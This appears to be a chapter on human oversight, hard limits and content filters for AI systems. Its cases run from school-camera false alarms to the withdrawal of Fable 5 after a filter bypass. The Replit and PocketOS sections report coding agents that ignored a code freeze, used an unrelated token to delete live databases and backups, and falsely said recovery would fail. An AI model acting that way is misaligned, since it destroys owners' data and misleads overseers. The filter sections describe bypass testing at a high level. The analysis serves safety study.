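Reports to the police carry a danger of their own when the alarm is false. In October 2025, software from a company called Omnilert, which looks for weapons in camera footage, flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student was holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what followed:

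- 7:04 p.m.: the software issued an alert for people to review.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: two school safety officials and a member of the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

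Police drew their guns on the student even though the review had worked almost perfectly as a check on the software. Three people with the authority to decide had looked at the alert and reached the right answer within about two minutes. But the principal passed on the alert 11 minutes after they had cancelled it. Under the school system's procedure, a cancelled alert leads to no police action. Other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed. Receiving the alerts gave them a way to start a police response without going through the review.

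According to GovTech, the superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert conceded a false positive but said that the system had responded as designed. This is true of the software, which is meant to send doubtful images to people. The statements are much less reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, because a correct decision had no effect on what the police did.

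Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found, according to the local news outlet The Banner, that the system had shown no bias, that it had reacted to the student's hand movement rather than the bag, and that staff needed more training with the technology. Training might well help, but it relies on a principal remembering the procedure while believing that a student has a gun. It would be more dependable if cancelling an alert removed it from every recipient's screen, or if the police checked an alert's status with the reviewers before sending anyone. Fewer false alerts would also have helped, though no detector will avoid them entirely.

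Comparing this case with Tumbler Ridge shows why it isn't safe for a company to report every alarming chat to the police. That policy will sometimes send armed officers to the home of somebody who was writing fiction. Human review is supposed to separate real threats from false alarms, but it works only if reviewers tell the police when the danger is real and the police don't act on the alert when it isn't.

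### A false intelligence report caught in time

Successful oversight seldom becomes public, but one case did in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and US forces prepared to intercept it.

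According to the AI Incident Database (Incident 1701), a special operations analyst had used an AI chatbot to analyse intelligence about the cargo. The chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts and reached a false conclusion. Aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report, found the error and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so details such as how close the US came to boarding the ship are hard to confirm.

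All five steps eventually worked. Somebody doubted the report, established that it was wrong, had the authority to halt the operation, halted it before the boarding, and got the order to the forces involved. But the analyst, who was also an overseer, had let the false conclusion through, as had everyone who passed the report on without checking its basis.

Alfred Churchill (2026), in *The gate that was never there*, uses the case to argue that companies should put a check in front of any irreversible action. Churchill, who writes for Workloft, a firm that runs AI agents, says the military had "nothing checking" the report before it acted. That is an overstatement, since by the same article's account officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. The recommendation is still good, because a check when the report was written would have been far safer than one with aircraft on the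 way. It is not clear whether a rule required the late check or somebody just happened to have doubts, which the military couldn't count on next time.

The officials also had advantages that the operator in Tempe lacked. They had time, because a naval operation takes a while to organise, and they could examine the intelligence behind the claim instead of relying on the chatbot's conclusion. The high stakes gave them a strong reason to check it again. An overseer who has only a few seconds and no independent information, and who has seen a long run of correct results, is doing a different job, even if a policy calls both jobs "human oversight".

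### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about their algorithms by requiring an official to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the rules require, so it does not protect the public from an algorithm's errors. Second, because people assume that oversight works, the rules make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use.

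The second flaw, which is the more original part of Ben Green's argument, is that ineffective human oversight can do harm by making agencies more willing to use flawed algorithms. An algorithm that is inaccurate, unfair or too rigid for a high-stakes decision ought to raise doubts about whether to use it at all. Requiring an official to approve each result weakens those doubts, so the agency can adopt the algorithm with a "false sense of security" and avoid accountability when harm follows. Green accepts that effective oversight could be a reasonable compromise between the benefits and risks of algorithms, so his case depends on the claim that oversight usually isn't effective.

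Several of the cases here support him. In Tempe, the software could hold back from braking partly because an operator was present, so relying on a person weakened the technical safeguards. The operator failed to prevent the crash, and the NTSB named her failure as the probable cause, ahead of the company's decisions. In the English exam case, requiring two members of staff to agree made a badly flawed program look more careful than it was.

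Ben Green's first claim is arguably too broad. The intelligence officials caught a serious error, and the reviewers in Baltimore County rejected a false alert within two minutes. Overseers seem to do better when they have something else to compare the system's output with and time to do so. Green could fairly answer that a rule requiring "human oversight" doesn't distinguish these conditions from those in Tempe, and that an agency will tend to choose the cheapest arrangement that satisfies the rule.

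Another reply is that organisations can improve oversight instead of abandoning it. Uber's cameras and OpenAI's rule to pause when in doubt both address known weaknesses without relying on people to try harder. But there is little evidence so far on how much harm either has prevented.

It is also unclear what should replace the overseer. For the people whose care hours the Arkansas program got wrong, an official who took complaints seriously was one of the few possible protections. Ben Green's argument implies instead that the state should reconsider using the program if nobody can reliably catch its errors. That is reasonable where the old method was tolerable, but harder to accept where officials working alone made at least as many mistakes as the program.

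The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Most of Ben Green's objection would no longer apply if agencies and companies could count human oversight as a safeguard only after showing that their overseers catch errors under working conditions. They can test this fairly easily for frequent decisions, such as benefit claims, by planting mistakes. Rare emergencies are harder to imitate, but Uber would not have needed to stage one because it already had recordings that showed whether its operators were watching the road.

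## Hard limits on what a system can reach or do

Even well-tested overseers will miss some errors. Engineers can reduce the damage by taking away a system's ability to do certain things, or by making those things reversible. Five kinds of hard limit are common:

| Hard limit | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions: the system gets only the access its task requires | An action that reaches something unrelated to the task | Mistakes within the task |
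| Separation of test from live data | An experiment that damages real records | A faulty change that somebody later releases |
| Caps on spending or rate | A small error that the system repeats many times | A single large action |
| Automatic brakes | A driver or program that reacts too late | Hazards that the sensors miss |
| Backups the system cannot touch | Permanent loss of data | Loss of work done since the last copy |

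Caps allow some harm but limit the total. If an agent that buys advertising can spend no more than $500 a day, a fault that nobody notices over a weekend costs at most $1,000. A cap on deletions works the same way when the system deletes records one at a time, but it is useless if one command can delete everything.

Backups protect data only if whatever destroys the original can't reach the copy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes an incident, not involving AI, in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but these did not protect it. It kept its data because it had another backup with a different company.

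### Written instructions and enforced permissions

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's behalf, and users often try to restrain it with written instructions, such as not to touch the live database. These instructions become part of the model's input. Models usually comply, but only if they recognise that the rule applies and give it enough weight against the rest of the input. Database permissions are enforced outside the model. The database checks the credentials sent with each request and rejects any request they don't cover, regardless of why the agent made it.

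Instructions are still useful because they can cover things that no permission system could enforce, such as keeping code easy to read. But they are a poor way to protect anything a company must not lose, as two users of coding agents discovered.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a company for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. By SaaStr's account, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. When its database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

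The agent could do this because it had direct access to the live database during development. Lemkin's team had not realised that the preview and live versions of the app shared a database. A separate database for development would have prevented the loss, and so would credentials that let the agent read live data but not change it. Either safeguard would have worked even if the agent ignored the freeze.

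Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but that he recovered it manually. A working recovery method is of little use if the user believes it doesn't exist, so people should check a damaged system themselves before accepting the agent's account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. It also improved its tools for restoring data and developed a planning-only mode for the agent. When Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* covered the separation, it was in beta. Replit's documentation now describes it as the normal arrangement, with the agent working on the development database and the published app using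 another.

"Categorically" is a little too strong, though. Replit creates the second database automatically on its current infrastructure, but developers of some older apps have to create one when they publish. Some users also dislike the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one developer understood the reasons for it but found it "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested pointing the live app at the development database or having the agent write a script to copy development data into the live one, either of which would restore some of the danger.

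### PocketOS, April 2026

The second deletion happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

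The agent searched for an API token, which is a password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. With one request, the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payments, calendars and emails.

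When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken a rule against destructive or irreversible "git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession. It is reasonable evidence of what the rules were, but weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write something plausible whether or not it is true. The rule is also narrower than Crane implies. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Most people would see that the same caution should apply, but with a written rule, the model has to make that inference itself.

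Crane and Railway disagree about the token's permissions. Crane says that every Railway token had full access to the account and that users had spent years asking for narrower ones. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. This customer's token had the broadest access available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

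Even one of Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens are restricted by where they work, not by what they can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage the web addresses of its live system, a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete its data. Crane wants customers to be able to restrict tokens by operation too, so that one made for managing web addresses can't delete anything.

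Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. This delay would have limited the harm, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, where deletions took effect immediately. Agents needed the delay more, because they are more likely than people to act on a wrong guess without hesitating.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. It also recovered all of PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate copies offsite for disasters and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane had no way of knowing this, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

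A delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample, but if an agent deleted an archive nobody opens, the deletion might go unnoticed for longer. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would stop a deletion before it began, but only if the owner read the message properly.

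Product features meant to restrain an agent can also be faulty. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent deleted files and terminated running programs despite instructions to halt. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

### Amazon's sign-off rule

Replit and Railway both responded with technical safeguards, but Amazon reportedly responded to a series of outages in early 2026 with a procedural control. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. In March, Amazon's website and shopping app had failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases. A briefing note obtained by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that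 each affected a lot of customers or systems. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established".

In Amazon's account, AI played a much smaller part. The company attributes the six-hour failure to an erroneous "software code deployment" and calls its review of the outages "part of normal business" in the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Press reports had also linked AI tools to two outages at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. Amazon called those "extremely limited", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, and said that one affected a single service in parts of mainland China.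 Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, recounts that Amazon blamed the cloud incidents on "user error, not AI error". ThreatCluster's *Amazon Faces Outages Linked to AI-Generated Code Changes* (2026) reports that Amazon also blamed misconfigured access controls.

If access controls were at fault in an outage, requiring a second person's approval addresses the problem only indirectly. Narrower permissions would stop the same mistake whether a person or an AI tool made it. "User error" and "AI error" are also less distinct than Amazon's phrase suggests, because a user who gives an agent too much access has made an error, but it does no harm until the agent uses that access.

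Sign-off makes more sense for the six-hour failure. Engineers who release code need permission to do so, and restricting permissions to the minimum won't stop them from releasing bad code, but an experienced reviewer can sometimes catch it. Reviewers who see mostly sound code may become less careful, though, much as the operator in Tempe did, and Amazon has laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, which may leave fewer people to review code. A hard limit could directly reduce how many customers a bad release affects. If software sends each change to 1% of customers first and reverses it automatically when purchases fall, a mistake that the senior engineer misses will interrupt far fewer orders.

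### What automatic emergency braking prevents

Researchers can rarely measure how much harm a hard limit prevents, but they have done so for automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The largest study comes from a partnership in which carmakers share safety data through MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation. Researchers combined carmakers' records of the equipment on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes, then compared vehicles with and without the system (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025).

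Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. According to MITRE, the reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023, so the technology seems to have improved. The crash reports came from 16 states and nine carmakers supplied data, so one unusually good model is unlikely to explain the result.

The partnership's earlier study, from 2022, is even more relevant to the choice between people and software because it also covered cars that only warned the driver. CarScoops reported that a warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16% and injuries by 19%, while a warning combined with automatic braking reduced crashes by 49% and injuries by 53%.

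The cars in these comparisons were not randomly assigned safety equipment. Buyers who choose it may drive more carefully, and newer cars differ in other ways. The researchers also counted only crashes reported to the police. Such differences could shift the figures, but they would have to be very large to account for a halving of crashes.

Automatic braking is much less effective at protecting people outside cars. Vehicles with a version designed to detect pedestrians had only 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. A person stepping into the road is probably harder to detect and predict than a car ahead. An automatic brake has to detect a danger before it can act, so it is a less absolute limit than a withheld permission.

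Automatic emergency braking can also activate when there is no danger, and CarExpert mentions reports of such "phantom" braking in some car models. False alarms give people a reason to disable a limit, and Uber had switched off the emergency brake on its test car in Tempe because of possible interference.

The braking studies measure protection against human drivers' mistakes, so they give no reason to expect that a restricted token would halve coding agents' accidents. They do show what a fair test requires, because the researchers knew which cars had the equipment and police recorded the crashes independently of the carmakers. A similar study of coding agents would need records of every agent's permissions, including those of agents that never deleted anything.

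### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The limits described so far restrict a simple action, such as deleting a volume. Limits on driving are harder to specify because the right action depends on the situation. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

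Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to the notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had not caused this fault until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and make the car drive on, letting the rule against blocking override the more important rule to wait.

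Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and by November 17 every affected car had new software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one from January 12. The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.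 Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The November fix could not have prevented this, because it dealt with a different reason for moving off. The software had stopped the car and requested help, and the car moved off because a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car passes a possible school bus. For instance, it could make the car wait until its own cameras no longer detect flashing lights, although some cars would then wait behind an ordinary parked bus.

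On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

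The fix did not end the violations, but it could have made them less frequent, even though a majority came after it. Only about two months passed between the wide release of the faulty update and the end of the repair, while NHTSA may have counted incidents for much of the following year. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA is keeping its total confidential and they don't know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

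Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a simpler limit, which was to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked whether the company would comply. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. A pause during those hours would have prevented most of the violations whatever their cause, including a remote assistant's mistake, though passengers would have lost service at busy times of day.

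Waymo has accepted limits of this kind for other faults. When its cars risked driving into closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while engineers worked on a fix. After a similar problem with flooded roads, it tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could operate. Faults have continued in situations the software must interpret. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 30 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

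## Filters that judge what goes in and out

Developers use filters, which can check millions of messages a day one by one, because whether a question about chemistry or computer security is dangerous depends on what the user asks for. A database can reject every deletion, but a chatbot that rejected every question on these subjects would be useless to students and engineers.

### From a score to a decision

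Most of these filters are themselves AI models, trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The filter gives each message a score, often between 0 and 1, that is roughly an estimated probability of harm. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the software acts on any message that scores higher.

An input filter scores what the user sends, and an output filter scores the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output filter at Anthropic that updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts off the answer once the score passes a threshold.

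Having a second language model read everything is slow and expensive. A cheaper kind of filter, called a probe, reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it runs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one at the AI company Reflection AI and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. In their example, the probe's score stays near zero for the first words of a harmful request, then climbs past the threshold partway through.

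A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also stops more harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two thresholds on 1,000 harmful hacking requests and 750 harmless security questions. At the higher threshold, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At the lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%, or 111 more harmful requests and about 28 more false alarms. In ordinary use, there would likely be more false alarms for each harmful request caught, because very few requests are harmful, while more than half of the test requests were.

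### Ten million messages a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. Its filter detects 95% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter misjudges only a small percentage of messages, yet fewer than one in eleven of its flags is correct. If a share *r* of messages is dangerous, and the filter flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)). When *r* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 100,000 of the 10 million messages were dangerous instead of 1,000, about nine in ten of the same filter's flags would be correct.

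Now suppose a lower threshold raises detection to 99% and false alarms to 1%. The filter catches 40 more dangerous messages a day but flags about 90,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,250 for each extra catch. That many false alarms would be unreasonable for a filter against rude jokes but might be acceptable for one against biological weapons.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold of a filter for hacking requests by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. In the example above, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 messages, while one percentage point of misses is only 10. These weights would therefore treat one missed dangerous message as about as bad as 1,000 flagged harmless ones. By that standard, 2,250 false alarms for each extra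 catch would be too many.

### Blocking and human review are different policies

If the company in the example blocks every message the filter flags, it will stop 950 dangerous messages a day and about 10,000 harmless ones. Most users will never notice, because only one harmless message in a thousand is affected. But the false alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security engineers and toxicologists, who may find the service useless.

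The company could let the messages through and send the flags to human reviewers instead. Harmless users would then lose only some privacy. But at five minutes each, 10,949 flags would take about 912 hours a day, or 114 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A user who sent a dangerous message would probably have the answer before a reviewer read it. Reviewers who find that ten flags out of eleven are false may also start dismissing real ones. If they dismissed one real flag in five, they would identify 760 dangerous messages a day.

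The threshold should therefore depend on what follows a flag. Refusing a request does little harm to a harmless user, so a company can tolerate many false flags that lead only to refusals. A ban or a call to the police does much more harm and needs better evidence than a single flag. Repeated flags on one account are better evidence, but weaker than they appear, because the same harmless behavior can trigger a filter repeatedly. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day may set off the same filter every day, whereas two false alarms in a row would be a one-in-a-million event if they occurred at random. A flag also protects people only if the action that follows can address the danger, which OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge account did not.

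Two other policies avoid some of these drawbacks. One is to send flagged messages to a second, more accurate filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger filter. The system flags 0.05% of traffic in the end. In a service with 10 million messages a day, the second filter would check 550,000 of them, more than any team of people could review, and about 5,000 would end in a refusal.

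The other option is to give flagged users a weaker service instead of none. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the software notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so the company can set a lower threshold for blocking.

### How filters differ from trained refusals

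A filter works differently from a model's trained refusal, though the two can look much alike to a user. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusal is the answer the model gives. It has no separate score or threshold to adjust, so developers usually have to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions to change it. A filter can stop a dangerous answer even when the model doesn't refuse the request.

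Filters can stop many attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, the model refused 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with filters added.

Trained refusals also vary a lot between models. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% and 37.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined no toxins. *BioFirewall* warns against treating a refusal as a judgement that the sequence is hazardous, since a model can decline because of the topic without examining the sequence.

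Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate filter model scored attempted attacks less similarly than two filter models did, and that pairing the probe with a filter model stopped more attacks than pairing two filter models. Two similar filters trained on the same examples are likely to have the same blind spots, which makes them more likely to fail on the same attack.

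### Error rates in the laboratory and in use

Live traffic shows how often a filter blocks messages but not how many dangerous ones it misses, because nobody labels the millions that get through. Laboratory tests can measure misses because their messages are labelled, but real users and attackers may behave differently. All the figures below come from developers testing their own filters.

| Filter | Where measured | Dangerous content missed | Content flagged |
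|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Live traffic | Unknown | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Live traffic for a month, scored without blocking | Unknown | 0.05% of all traffic |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 (Kramár and colleagues) | Laboratory | 8.6% of short attacks; 42.5% of attacks disguised by an AI | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts; 6.7% of harmless security questions |
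| Reflection AI, 2026 (Alfano and colleagues) | Laboratory | 6.9% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless test conversations; 0.56% of harmless coding sessions |

The fall from 0.38 points to 0.05% overstates how much Anthropic's newer design improved on the older one. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. The reduction in computing is clearer. The 2025 filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and in the team's comparison, the 2026 system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the older design.

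Reflection AI's figures are for whole conversations, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. A long conversation offers many chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages at random, it would interrupt almost 10% of harmless conversations that were 100 messages long. The probe also slowed Reflection AI's model. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe reduced its output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on an extra processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

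Long inputs also make dangerous content easier to miss. One standard type of probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those hidden in very long documents. A redesigned probe, shown in the table, missed only 3% of the hidden attacks but 26% of attacks that unfolded gradually over several messages, so a filter that does well on single questions may be much weaker in conversation. Google has put probes informed by this research into Gemini but hasn't published their error rates in use.

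Determined attackers are the hardest test for these filters. Anthropic paid people to look for ways round its 2026 system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This is encouraging, but the new rate is very uncertain because a second discovery would have doubled it. Experts outside the paid programme had also found broad ways round an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

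Alfano and colleagues tested a filter by replaying recorded attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model. The filter reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking software had never faced this filter, so it could not adapt as real attackers would.

Even a filter with a low error rate helps only when it is switched on. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

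### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, but considered Fable 5 fit for general release because of its filters and other safeguards.

Anthropic set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". In a later post, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. The filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. They also block a large share of low-risk requests. The fourth group, benign work such as debugging, should get through, but the filters block some of it because of the margin. Harmful and harmless requests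 are hard to tell apart, partly because a tester with the owner's permission and a criminal without it can send identical messages.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a gap in the filters. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury secretary on June 11. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the gap or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

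Officials said the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also blamed the company for not taking the request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials had given no details in their first call. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department undersecretary, told a congressional committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

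Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the demonstration it had seen used the bypass to find a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without it. The company said that none of the bypasses disclosed to it had led to harm. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and argued that withdrawing models over narrow gaps would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected.

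Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. This is good evidence that the demonstration itself added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked. The government was concerned about the latter, and published no findings on it that outsiders could check.

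The absence of harm is also only limited reassurance, because the model had been public for just three days and the order was meant to act before any harm occurred. Still, this was a weakness found in time rather than a deployment incident, because there is no record of harm or an interrupted attack.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block new ones. According to Anthropic, government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, withdrawing the model from everyone for more than two weeks seems hard to justify, since a narrower fix was possible.

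The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a gap was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find and use it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other features. Amazon's finding would probably score 0 by Anthropic's account, but it would score much higher by the government's. The scale would have focused both sides on what the bypass added, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

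Raising a filter's threshold lets through more harmless requests but also more dangerous ones, whereas a better filter can reduce false alarms without missing more dangerous requests. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but the company gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether it accepted more risk.

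The filter still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Making a vaccine can require growing the same pathogen that a weapon would use, and even an excellent filter can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same request. Anthropic plans to give approved researchers access for this work, so access would depend on the user's permissions.

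## Does checklist governance produce paperwork without reducing harm?

Under Anthropic's plan to give approved researchers access to blocked biology work, somebody will have to decide whom to approve, probably by reading documents about their research and their laboratories. Much of AI governance works this way. A rule asks for an audit, an assessment or a signed statement, and an organisation complies by supplying one. Critics call this checklist governance and argue that it produces paperwork while the harm continues. Their argument has four steps:

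1. Organisations can satisfy the rules by producing documents.
2. They can produce the documents without changing how the system behaves, which is paper compliance.
3. The rules therefore do not reduce harm.
4. The documents may even increase harm, because people trust a system that they would otherwise have doubted.

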